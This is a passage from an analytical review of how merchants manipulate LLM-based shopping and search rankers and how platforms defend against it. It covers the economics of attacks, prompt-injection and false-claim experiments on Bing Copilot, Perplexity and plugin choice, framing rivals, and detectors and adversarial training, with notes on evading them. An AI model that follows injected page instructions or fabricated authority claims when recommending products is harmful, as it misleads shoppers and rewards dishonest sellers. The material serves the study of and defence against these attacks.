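A researcher who gets an invented kettle to the top of a language model's list can publish the result, but a merchant who does the same with a real kettle earns nothing until somebody buys it. The merchant may also lose their account if the platform notices the manipulation.

| | Researcher | Commercial competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A success rate that others can check | More profit |
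| Measure of success | A changed label, score or rank | Sales, or signs of them such as visits from an assistant |
| Access | Model weights or a paid interface; test sets | Seller accounts, dashboards, agencies, feedback from the live system |
| Budget | Fixed before the experiment | Whatever the extra profit justifies |
| Repetition | Many items under the same conditions | A few products, for as long as they sell |
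| Need for readable text | Automatic measures or a small panel of readers | Shoppers who see the text must still want to buy |
| Disclosure | Publishes the method and warns the companies affected | Usually hides the method |

Researchers count changed outputs because a program can check thousands of them, but a merchant values a higher rank only for the sales it brings. First place for "kettle for a caravan" might sell two kettles a month, while third place for "kettle" sells 200. Merchants can't always trace those sales. In a Wall Street Journal column that Mint carried, the agency founder Aleyda Solis points out that someone who gets a recommendation from ChatGPT may then open the Amazon app to buy the product, so nobody records the referral. Hu (2025) writes in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* that sellers can usually see ranking positions,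 citations, visits from links and changes in the answers.

Merchants rarely have the ranker's weights, but this may not limit them much, since in GEO-Bench the suffixes optimised on the weights did worse than text found by querying the ranker. Unlike most researchers, merchants also have accounts with a sales history and dashboards that show which searches led to purchases. An agency can also draw on its experience with other clients.

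A researcher might allow 50 queries per text so that others can compare results. A merchant can keep going as long as they expect the next attempt to earn more than it costs. The merchant's budget can therefore be much larger or much smaller than the researcher's. For example, a merchant won't spend $2,000 promoting a kettle that earns $500 a year, even if the method does well in a benchmark.

Repeated attempts can make a low success rate useful to a merchant. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a merchant who makes 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Real attempts aren't independent, because whatever defeated the first may also defeat the second. Persistence still helped in Caville and colleagues' tests on Claude, where few trials succeeded at the first attempt. Unlike a researcher, who can stop after succeeding,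 a merchant then has to hold the position while rivals and the platform make changes.

Shoppers are a stricter test of readability than a similarity score, unless an assistant rewrites the listing before they see it.

Researchers avoid harming real businesses, so they mostly promote invented products, often on subjects where nobody else is competing. The published evidence is therefore weakest for established markets with real rivals, the markets that matter most to a merchant.

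### When an attack pays

For a merchant who cares only about expected profit, an attack is worth making when

$$G > C + dF.$$

Here $G$ is the expected extra profit, $C$ is the cost of the attack, $d$ is the probability of detection and $F$ is the penalty, meaning everything the merchant would lose if caught. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game weighed only the gain against the cost, because a blocked message brought no further penalty.

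Suppose a merchant makes $12 on each kettle and is considering adding invented test results to the listing. The merchant thinks this has a 25% chance of getting the kettle into the top three, which would bring 50 more sales a month for four months. The expected extra profit is 0.25 × 50 × 4 × $12, or $600. Rewriting the listing costs $150. The platform has a 5% chance of detecting the attack and closing the account, which would cost the merchant $6,000 in future profit, so the expected loss from detection, $dF$, is $300. The attack is profitable on average, because the $600 expected gain exceeds the $450 total of the rewriting cost and the expected loss.

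If the chance of detection were 10%, the right-hand side would be $750 and the attack wouldn't pay. The attack breaks even when the chance of detection is (600 − 150) / 6,000, or 7.5%.

A new seller whose account is worth only $500 has much less to lose. At a 5% risk of detection, the attack has an expected cost of $175, and it stays profitable until the risk reaches 90%. Threatening to close accounts therefore does little to deter sellers who can easily open new ones.

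The inequality is a simplification. Early detection would also reduce $G$, because the extra sales would stop, and merchants can only guess at $d$. They would compare the attack with honest uses of the same $150, such as advertising. $F$ can include legal penalties, which a later section covers. Still, a researcher's success rate includes neither $d$ nor $F$, so the method that does best in a benchmark may be one that no established merchant would risk.

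### What fake reviews earn

Fake reviews provide the best evidence of how real businesses respond to these incentives. Sellers used them long before language models recommended products, and economists have measured who posts them and what they earn.

In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier couldn't tell which hotel reviews were fake, so they compared two websites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

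The study compared the gap in bad reviews between the two sites for different kinds of hotel. Suppose bad reviews are 5 percentage points more common on TripAdvisor than on Expedia for isolated hotels, but 9 points more common for hotels with a neighbour within half a kilometre. Harsher users on TripAdvisor would widen the gap equally for both kinds of hotel, and if hotels with neighbours were worse, they would get more bad reviews on both sites. The extra 4 points could therefore come from fake reviews posted by the neighbours.

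The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, equal to about a fifth of the average hotel's 37 five-star reviews. They also estimated that a hotel next door to such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated one, equal to about a fifth of the average hotel's 30 one- and two-star reviews.

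The difference between owners fits the inequality, because a company with many hotels risks the reputation of all of them if one manager's fake reviews come to light, so its $F$ is higher. But the estimates depend on the assumption that users of the two sites feel the same way about chains, owners and neighbouring hotels.

Luca and Zervas (*Fake It Till You Make It*, 2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, using the reviews that Yelp's algorithm had filtered out as a stand-in for fake ones. The algorithm had filtered roughly 16% of reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants were more likely to commit review fraud when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to do so. Restaurants that faced more competition were more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews.

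The true share of fake reviews could be higher or lower than 16%, because a filter misses some fakes and catches some honest reviews. The filter could also have produced part of the pattern if it treated reviews of little-known restaurants more strictly. Luca and Zervas therefore checked their main results against businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews.

Neither study shows how much money fake reviews bring in. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, addresses this question by summarising their research on Amazon, published in full as *The Market for Fake Reviews*. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers offered to compensate customers for buying a product and leaving a positive review. Over nine months, the assistants recorded about 1,500 products promoted this way, and the researchers then followed each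 one on Amazon.

After recruiting for fake reviews began, weekly reviews nearly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for several weeks, although their ratings began to slip after two weeks. A campaign of fake reviews can therefore improve a product's ranking without changing its description.

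Part of the rise in sales may have had other causes, because many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge gained little from it, so their products could serve as a comparison group. The researchers estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank, its place in Amazon's list of best-selling products, by about 16%, which is not the same as a 16% increase in units sold.

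Economists had disagreed about which sellers would buy more fake reviews. In one model from 2006, sellers of good products bought more, so the reviews would act as advertising that helps customers find good products. In another from the same year, sellers of poor products spent more. The Amazon results support the second model. Eight weeks after recruiting stopped, the average weekly rating had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1 and the share of one-star reviews had risen, especially for newer products. Ratings were bound to fall somewhat once the paid reviews stopped, but 4.1 is also below the average of 4.3 from before recruiting began.

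A seller who keeps buying reviews also becomes easier to detect, so $d$ in the inequality rises with each campaign. Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews* describes research in which products with fake reviews stood out because they shared a fairly small group of reviewers.

A seller can make false claims in its own listing without recruiting reviewers. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested such claims with skincare products on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. When a real brand competed with nine invented ones and every product had the same price, rating and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In a later test against a single invented brand, adding claims of scientific authority, such as a fabricated clinical trial, to the invented brand's description raised its success rate from about 4% to 73%. Claims that stock was running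 low raised it to only 12%.

Chu and Hou calculated that the authority claims had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars, a 15.3% price cut or 1.9 times as many reviews. If the same held for a $40 kettle, a false sentence would help as much as a $6 discount and would cost almost nothing to write. But on Claude, the success rate rose from 14% with subtle claims to 55% with moderate ones, then fell to 9% with aggressive ones, so a seller would need feedback to find the right level.

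### An early demonstration on commercial systems

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that text on a web page could make commercial AI search engines favour one product over another. They called this a Preference Manipulation Attack. Some of their attacks were prompt injections, while others only made claims. They assumed the attacker owned the page and had no access to the model's internals.

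Researchers from ETH Zürich put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own website. In the first test, Microsoft's Bing Copilot had to choose between two comparable cameras, and without an attack it always recommended both. When one page contained a prompt injection, Bing recommended the camera on that page 2.5 times as often as the other. Since the attacker's camera was already in every answer, the attacker could gain only if Bing stopped recommending the other one.

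The next test set invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an attack. With an attack, the rate rose to 59.4%, about the same as the 57.9% for the real cameras. One answer could recommend several cameras, so these rates need not add up to 100%.

The queries made this much easier than it would be for a seller, because they named the test website and, in the comparison with real brands, also listed the invented cameras by name. A shopper wouldn't ask for a camera that nobody has heard of. The 59.4% therefore applies only once the search engine has found the page, and a seller would first have to make the page rank well enough for that. The page might not have to rank very high, though. Nestaas and colleagues found that in half of a set of searches on popular topics, Bing Copilot read at least one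 page that ranked below tenth in Bing's ordinary results.

The researchers also tried a query that didn't name the website. They added a note to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. On Perplexity, three models repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which they read the page. This shows that an attack can work in an ordinary web search, but a page selling cameras has far more competitors than a page describing one university laboratory.

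The last group of tests concerned plugins, which are outside tools that a language model can call. The model picks a plugin by reading its description, much as it picks a product by reading a listing. An attack made GPT-4 or Claude 3 up to 7.2 times as likely to choose the attacker's plugin as a comparable one. Wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors worked even without an instruction to choose it, but simple praise did not.

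The researchers informed the affected companies in March 2024 and published after 90 days. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protection. The systems they tested are now more than two years old, so the success rates are not estimates for current assistants. But Caville and colleagues tested newer Claude models and also found that persuasive claims can replace instructions.

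### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if they all act selfishly, each ends up worse off than if none had. The invented numbers below show how this could happen to four kettle sellers when an AI assistant can recommend several kettles in one answer.

| Sellers who attack | How often the assistant recommends each attacker | How often it recommends each of the others |
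|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80% |
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 25% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |
| 4 | 45% | – |

A seller that isn't yet attacking always gains by starting. The first of the four sellers to attack raises its recommendation rate from 80% to 95%, the second from 40% to 70%, the third from 25% to 55% and the last from 15% to 45%. But once all four attack, the assistant recommends each of them 45% of the time, down from 80% when none did.

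Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend a product from four listings and varied how many of the listings contained an attack. An attack made a listing more likely to be recommended whether or not the others contained one, but every listing was recommended less often as attacks became common. Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several attacks.

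All sellers can lose at once in this setting because an answer may recommend fewer products, or none. When the number of places is fixed, as in Puerto and colleagues' test of rewriting, sellers can't all lose ground, so if they all attack, as a group they lose only what they spent on the attacks.

Chu and Hou tested the dilemma with marketing claims instead of prompt injection. One established brand kept a neutral description while zero, one, three, six or all nine of its invented challengers added authority claims. The model recommended one product each time, and never a challenger without such claims. The last column below is the established brand's loss divided by the number of challengers making the claims.

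| Challengers making authority claims | Established brand's share | Average share of each challenger making them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

When every challenger made the same kind of claim, the claims no longer set any of them apart, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. This confirms that each seller has a reason to make such claims and that the gain shrinks as more sellers do. It is weaker evidence of a true prisoner's dilemma, because the challengers started with no recommendations. Even a 0.7% share leaves them better off unless the claims cost more than that share brings in.

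Chu and Hou describe the claims as legitimate marketing language that a platform can't easily block, but some of the claims cited clinical trials that never took place. A platform could reasonably prohibit those claims, though it would have to check whether each trial was real.

Sellers compete in the same market month after month, so the threat of retaliation might deter them from attacking each other. Hu analyses this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds that restraint is more likely when attacks are expensive or sellers care more about future profits. Hu also finds that a defence that makes attacks succeed less often can encourage sellers to attack.

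In a simplified example with invented numbers, two sellers equally share a market worth $1,000 a month. An attack costs $30, and if only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market for the month. If both succeed, the assistant's answers become so poor that 60% of the business disappears. A seller who attacks gets an advantage for one month, then both sellers attack each other for two months.

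| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain in the first month | Loss over the next two months | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $70 | $84 | No |
| 50% | $220 | $210 | Yes |
| 90% | $420 | $546 | No |

At a 50% success rate, the expected initial gain is $220, which is half of $500 less the $30 cost of the attack. In each of the next two months, there is a 25% chance that both sellers' attacks succeed, which costs each seller an average of $75, plus $30 for the attack. Those two months cost each seller $210 in total, slightly less than the initial gain. A platform that cut the success rate from 90% to 50% would therefore make attacking worthwhile, because it would reduce the damage from mutual attacks by more than it reduced the initial gain. Cutting the rate to 20% would remove the incentive.

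The example assumes that each seller can see when the other attacks. Hu makes the same assumption and notes that real sellers usually see only public signs such as rankings. A seller whose kettle drops three places can't easily tell whether a rival attacked or the platform updated its model, which makes retaliation, and therefore restraint, harder to maintain.

None of this work shows what sellers on the open web will eventually do. Martinez makes that point about the experiments with four listings, and recommends that future tests compare markets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents use a technique. The outcome may also depend on what the platform rewards. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulated a platform that penalised suspicious text and also rewarded facts supported by sources. It got more substantial rewrites and better answers than a platform that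 used conventional defences.

### Attacks on rivals

Sellers can also gain by demoting a rival's item, but in a crowded market they usually gain more by promoting their own. If the seller in fifth place pushes the leader to the bottom of the list, the sellers in second, third and fourth place also move up without doing anything. When only two sellers compete, the attacker gets the whole benefit.

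For a competitor to gain from attacking a rival's product, the two products must also be substitutes. Mayzlin and colleagues point out that someone who reads one book on a subject may well buy another, so an author may gain little from attacking a rival's book. A traveller needs only one hotel for the night, so a hotel may gain more from attacking a rival.

A relevance model scores each document separately, so sellers have few ways to lower a competitor's ranking. Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to do this in traditional search, apart from removing links to the competitor's page. With an LLM ranker, though, a seller can criticise a competitor on a page the seller controls and affect how the model judges that competitor.

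The criticism can even come from a third page. In one test, researchers used a separate page to instruct Bing to cite only one invented newspaper and ignore the others. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks in which a page promoted its own product. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, so a company that used such a page could plausibly deny any connection to it.

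An attacker could also plant praise for a rival, hoping the platform will blame and punish the rival. Nestaas and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote about prohibited search techniques. In this case, the attacker wants the platform to detect the manipulation.

Suppose a seller spends $100 on obviously fake praise for a competing kettle. There is a 30% chance that the platform suspends the competitor, which would be worth $2,000 to the attacker, and a 70% chance that the praise helps the competitor and costs the attacker $300 in lost sales. The expected profit is $600 − $210 − $100, or $290, before allowing for the risk that the platform traces the praise to the attacker. If the platform only deleted the fake praise it detected, the attacker would have nothing to gain. Severe automatic penalties can therefore give sellers a motive to frame competitors, unless the platform can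 establish who wrote the text.

Evidence that companies sabotage one another is thin, and most of it concerns reviews. The hotel study inferred fake negative reviews from a statistical pattern, and the Yelp study relied mainly on a filter's decisions. The Amazon study covered only positive reviews. For AI search, the demonstrations used invented targets, and the commercial cases that Microsoft and Reddit moderators reported were all attempts at promotion. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company pushing a named rival down in an assistant's answers, or of a company planting praise for a rival to get it punished.

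Attacks on a rival's product may still happen undetected. The victim would see only a fall in sales or recommendations, which has many innocent explanations, and the attacker has every reason to keep quiet. A seller who promotes a product, by contrast, leaves text that names the beneficiary.

### Agencies that sell recommendations

Businesses can pay agencies to get them recommended. According to Mint, a growing number of small and midsize companies are "paying big bucks" for favourable mentions by chatbots, but the column gives no prices. Other prices in this market are only loosely comparable. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese company $14 for a campaign of 13 posts, and Mayzlin and colleagues reported in 2014 that people on the website Fiverr would write a positive or negative hotel review for $5.

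Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage, told the columnist that it publishes a "brand authority statement" about a client on at least ten websites, typically ones that belong to other clients. For a hot tub company, the statement might be that its product is the highest-rated for sciatica. Bailyn says this can be enough to convince ChatGPT.

The arrangement gives each client access to websites that a merchant working alone wouldn't have. It also links the clients, so a platform that identified the statements on one site could look for the same wording on the rest. Whether the practice is manipulation depends partly on whether the statement is true. If nobody has rated hot tubs for sciatica, "highest-rated" is invented, and repeating it on ten sites makes it look as though ten independent sources agree.

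Bailyn claims that AI systems now account for an average of 44% of his clients' referral traffic, meaning visits through links from other sites and apps. A year earlier, he says, 90% of that traffic came from Google. These are a seller's figures for his own customers, and they don't show what the agency contributed. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, found that visits from chatbots had tripled across the web in a year, to more than 230 million a month, so his clients would probably have received more of them anyway. Measuring the agency's effect would require a comparison with similar companies that hadn't hired an agency.

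Chatbots name Bailyn or his company when someone asks about leading authorities on GEO, and the column also treats this as proof of his skill. GEO is a favourable case for him, though, because it is a new field in which agencies have a strong motive to write about themselves. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explains in the same column that a model is easier to sway on subjects it has less information about. Many of Bailyn's clients, such as makers of industrial fittings, are similarly obscure.

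Merchants may soon be able to compare an agency's fee with the price of an advertisement. Chu and Hou report that in February 2026 OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some American users. OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence the answers. If shoppers trust the answer more than the advertisement below it, a place in the answer could be worth more to a merchant, but merchants can't buy one from OpenAI.

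OpenAI told the columnist that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources, and Google said that its AI search features rely on ranking systems that have countered tactics such as keyword stuffing for years. Neither gave figures. Bailyn said he had been unable to stop ChatGPT from saying that a client's company was based in China, as the client wanted, because major news organisations had already reported its origins.

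## Detecting manipulated text and limiting its effect

A platform can protect its rankings from manipulated text by cleaning up the characters, looking for signs of manipulation, training the target model to be harder to fool, or limiting how much any one text counts. Each of these defences can also harm honest sellers, and an attacker who knows about a defence can often write text that evades it.

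### Normalising characters

Computers can store the same visible text in more than one way. The "é" in "café" may be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent character, and a classifier that splits the two versions into different tokens may score them differently. Normalisation converts such variants to one standard form before the model processes them, which undoes edits that change the stored characters but not what a reader sees.

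In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked a model that reads a message and picks one of several labelled options. They applied 81 kinds of edit to 566 synthetic texts. Some changed only the characters, and others added a sentence telling the model what to pick. The most damaging character edit caused one version of the model to get 72% of its previously correct answers wrong.

The two Intel researchers then wrote two filters, which normalise characters and delete sentences containing phrases typical of injected instructions. They based the narrow filter on a few kinds of attack and froze it before seeing results for the others. They wrote the broad filter with all the kinds in mind. Against character edits that the narrow filter wasn't designed for, it reduced the share of lost answers from 34.9% to 23.7%, while the broad filter reduced it to 1.5%. The narrow filter made the added sentences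 it was based on 72% less successful, but made new sentences only 27% less successful.

Neither filter reduced this model's accuracy on unaltered text. Filtering may do more damage to real listings than to synthetic ones, because some writing systems need characters that a poorly designed filter would delete. The broad filter also slightly increased the success rate of attacks that pad a message with extra sentences.

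An attacker can adapt by trying more wordings. With the narrow filter in place, the average new string worked on 18% of texts, but 84% of texts were vulnerable to at least one of 34 strings. Normalisation takes little computation and is probably worth doing anyway, but it won't stop a kettle listing that makes false claims in ordinary characters.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the $i$th of $n$ tokens the probability $p_i$, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

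$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If an attacker replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 43. A filter rejects texts whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

A perplexity filter catches the gibberish that gradient searches tend to produce. In GEO-Bench, Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited description by the original's. The ratio averaged 9.0 for STS, 4.3 for StealthRank and 1.6 for RAF. It was below 1 for TAP and the six most effective rewriting styles, so their text was more predictable than the merchants' own. The filter therefore catches the least effective attacks in that benchmark but misses the most effective ones.

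A long description can also hide a short string of gibberish when perplexity is averaged over the whole text. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens and used the highest score. Such a filter alone caught only 3% to 5% of fluent, persuasive attacks. The paper's perplexity limit was also too high for StealthRank's published suffixes. It caught 22% of them, and a limit less than half as high would still have flagged only 1% of the honest descriptions in that collection.

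Honest listings full of part numbers or unusual brand names can also have high perplexity, so a strict limit penalises some honest sellers. Attackers get around the limit by having a language model write the text, which costs them almost nothing.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

A platform can also train a classifier on examples of honest and manipulated text. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark for this in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*. They used three attacks on relevance models to produce about 144,000 altered passages for training and 10,000 for testing: PRADA swaps in synonyms, IDEM adds a sentence, and PAT adds a few tokens at the start.

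The table gives the accuracy of a detector built on RoBERTa. Half of the test passages were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attacks in the training data | Tested on PRADA | Tested on PAT | Tested on IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The detector was nearly perfect on attacks it had been trained on but usually no better than chance on the others. It had apparently learned patterns specific to one program rather than general signs of manipulation. A grammar checker that had not been trained on any attacks scored about 73% across all three attacks, and a perplexity filter scored about 61%.

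Chen and colleagues also ran the detectors on search results, with up to three altered passages among roughly 1,000 candidates per query. They scored each list by the reciprocal rank of the relevant passage, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, with 0 for anything below tenth. The average score was 0.392 without an attack and 0.360 with one. Removing every passage the perplexity filter flagged lowered the average further, to 0.273, because the filter often flagged the relevant passage.

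The RoBERTa detector trained on all three attacks raised the average to 0.384. It wrongly discarded 1.6% of the unaltered passages, or about 16 per query, while removing at most three altered ones. Search quality still improved because the relevant passage was rarely among the 16. A version that also took the query as input was more accurate but lowered the average to 0.345. The attacks make a passage resemble the query, so this version probably learned to flag passages that resemble it, including relevant ones.

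These figures are from 2023 and cover three attacks on one small ranker. The results for Khan and P's narrow filter suggest that detectors are still weak against unfamiliar attacks, so an attacker can evade them by using a method that wasn't in their training data.

### A language model as judge

A language model can judge a description by its meaning, so it may recognise an attack without training on examples. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same rate as a keyword filter with a list of 78 promotional words and phrases. Wherever a filter flagged an edit, they restored the original text and measured how much of the rank gain remained.

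The table shows this for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the results with both filters applied, with the judge's threshold adjusted so that together they flagged 10% of the originals.

| Method | Edits the judge flagged | Rank gain (NRG), no filter | NRG after the judge | NRG after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TAP, suffixes by Llama | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
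| TAP, suffixes by Qwen | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Citations | 63% | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Statistics | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |

The share of edits flagged can be a poor guide to the harm prevented. The judge flagged 31% of the Content Improvement edits but removed only 14% of their gain, because most of the edits it caught hadn't raised the product's ranking. The keyword filter did much better on that style, which is full of promotional words. Rewrites in a confident tone got past the judge almost as often as honest text.

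TAP's suffixes were much harder to detect when Qwen wrote them. Qwen was also the judge, so it may have been less likely to flag its own writing, though the benchmark can't confirm that.

A platform has to pick a single score above which it flags a description, and choosing that threshold is difficult. The judge scored a random TAP edit by Llama higher than a random original description 95% of the time, but it still missed 40% of the edits at the threshold used here. The right threshold also varies between catalogues. When the researchers chose one that gave a 5% false-positive rate on four of their product collections and applied it to the fifth, the judge flagged 43% of the fifth collection's honest descriptions.

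The judge in SCI-Defense gets more specific instructions. It scores five persuasive techniques from 0 to 1: appeals to authority, claims that everybody is buying the product, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. A weighted average of the five counts, but one very high score is enough to trigger a flag. If $m$ is the highest of the five and is at least 0.65, the overall score is at least

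$$0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65),$$

and the system flags anything that scores 0.55 or more. A kettle listing that scores 0.8 for attacking rivals and 0 for everything else gets 0.59 and a flag. One that scores 0.7 on two techniques and 0 on the rest gets 0.53 and passes.

Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks. In each attack, a language model wrote a fake product analysis or customer review and revised it until the item ranked first or five rounds had passed. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the analyses and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three.

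These attacks were unusually easy to spot. Their median length was 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest text, and a filter that checked only length caught over 80% of them. That filter failed when the researchers cut the attacks to the length of honest text. SCI-Defense at its normal threshold hardly helped either, as 15% to 19% of the shortened attacks still reached the top three, about the same as with no defence. However, shortening the attacks also made them less effective, since 51% of the full-length versions had reached the top three.

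SCI-Defense also did worse on web pages, where it caught 50% of the fake analyses. It mostly misses attacks that don't rely on argument. It flagged 70% of rewrites with invented expert quotations, but under 3% of those with invented statistics, stuffed keywords or a confident tone. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged them, and using one model for all three may have made detection easier. The paper lists TopCited.ai, which already uses SCI-Defense, among its affiliations, so an independent test would be useful.

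Judging requires one language model call per candidate. A platform could save money by judging each listing once and storing the answer, but SCI-Defense also gives the judge the names of the other candidates so that it can detect attacks on them. A stored answer may therefore not be valid when the other candidates change.

An attacker who knows about the judge can test drafts on a similar model until one passes, or include instructions to the judge in the text. Neither team tested its judge on text optimised to fool it, so both sets of detection rates may be too high.

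### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common manipulation is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose 2% of a marketplace's 100,000 listings are manipulated, and its detector catches 60% of those but also flags 6% of the honest ones. GEO-Bench's judge achieved these rates against suffixes that Llama wrote for TAP. The detector would flag 1,200 manipulated listings and 5,880 honest ones, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

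| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 5,880 | 92,120 | 98,000 |
| Total | 7,080 | 92,920 | 100,000 |

Only 1,200 of the 7,080 flags are right, or 17%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of listings that are manipulated, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

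$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If the marketplace demoted every listing it flagged, it would punish almost five honest sellers for each dishonest one. If it instead paid people $2 per flag to check them all, it would spend $14,160, or $11.80 for each manipulated listing found, and would still miss 800 manipulated listings.

A lower false-positive rate helps far more than a higher detection rate. Catching every manipulated listing with the same 6% false-positive rate would raise the share of correct flags only to 25%. On its own test, SCI-Defense caught about 93% of manipulated items and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. At those rates, 61% of flags would be correct, but that share would fall to 13% if only 0.2% of listings were manipulated. Nobody knows the true share of manipulated listings on most platforms, so a detector that works well on a balanced benchmark may be unusable on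 a real catalogue.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer adds altered texts to the target model's training data and penalises the model for falling for them. The model itself becomes harder to fool, so nobody has to decide which listings to flag. For relevance models, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss whenever an altered text $d'$ outscores the original $d$ for a query $q$:

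$$w\,\max\bigl(0,\; s(q,d') - s(q,d)\bigr)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ is the weight given to robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. If a pointless edit raises a kettle's score from 0.6 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.09$w$. There is no penalty if the edit doesn't raise the score.

Models were trained against several attacks, separately and together, and these results are for a pointwise reranker. For the HotFlip attack, which uses gradients to swap tokens, the number of editing steps is a better measure than the success rate because the attacker had up to 512 steps.

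| Training | HotFlip attacks that succeeded | Average steps | Added sentences that raised the score | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Against HotFlip | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Against added text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training against token swaps gave no protection from added sentences, and training against added text made token-swap attacks slightly easier. The model trained against both was generally the most robust, and its search quality didn't suffer. Similar training also protected reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it is being trained.

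A patient attacker with the model's weights still nearly always succeeded. The combined training raised the average number of attack steps from 62 to 151, which could be a serious obstacle for a merchant who has to publish every attempt but hardly matters to someone with a copy of the model. The sentences added in this test were random, and sentences written to resemble the query would be harder to train against.

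Khan and P similarly found that training on known attacks cut the success rate of unfamiliar injected sentences from 33% to 3%, but character edits still did almost as much damage as before. An attacker who could choose the best of 34 strings for each text still succeeded on 58% of the texts.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared adversarial training of moderation classifiers with their own repair, which switches off two attention heads. Switching off the heads looked better on human-written comments. It raised BERT's accuracy on altered comments from zero to 66.0%, compared with 42.7% for one form of adversarial training, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary comments by only 0.2 percentage points.

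That result is much less impressive than it looks, because at least 88% of the successful attacks on this classifier had altered harmless comments, so a classifier that approved everything would have done better than 66% on them. It would also have been right for 92% of the ordinary comments. Switching off the heads, which mainly detect abuse, makes the classifier less likely to flag any comment, so this repair could let more abuse through. For RoBERTa, the loss in accuracy on ordinary comments grew from 1.7 points when 10% of them were abusive to 36.9 points when 90% were.

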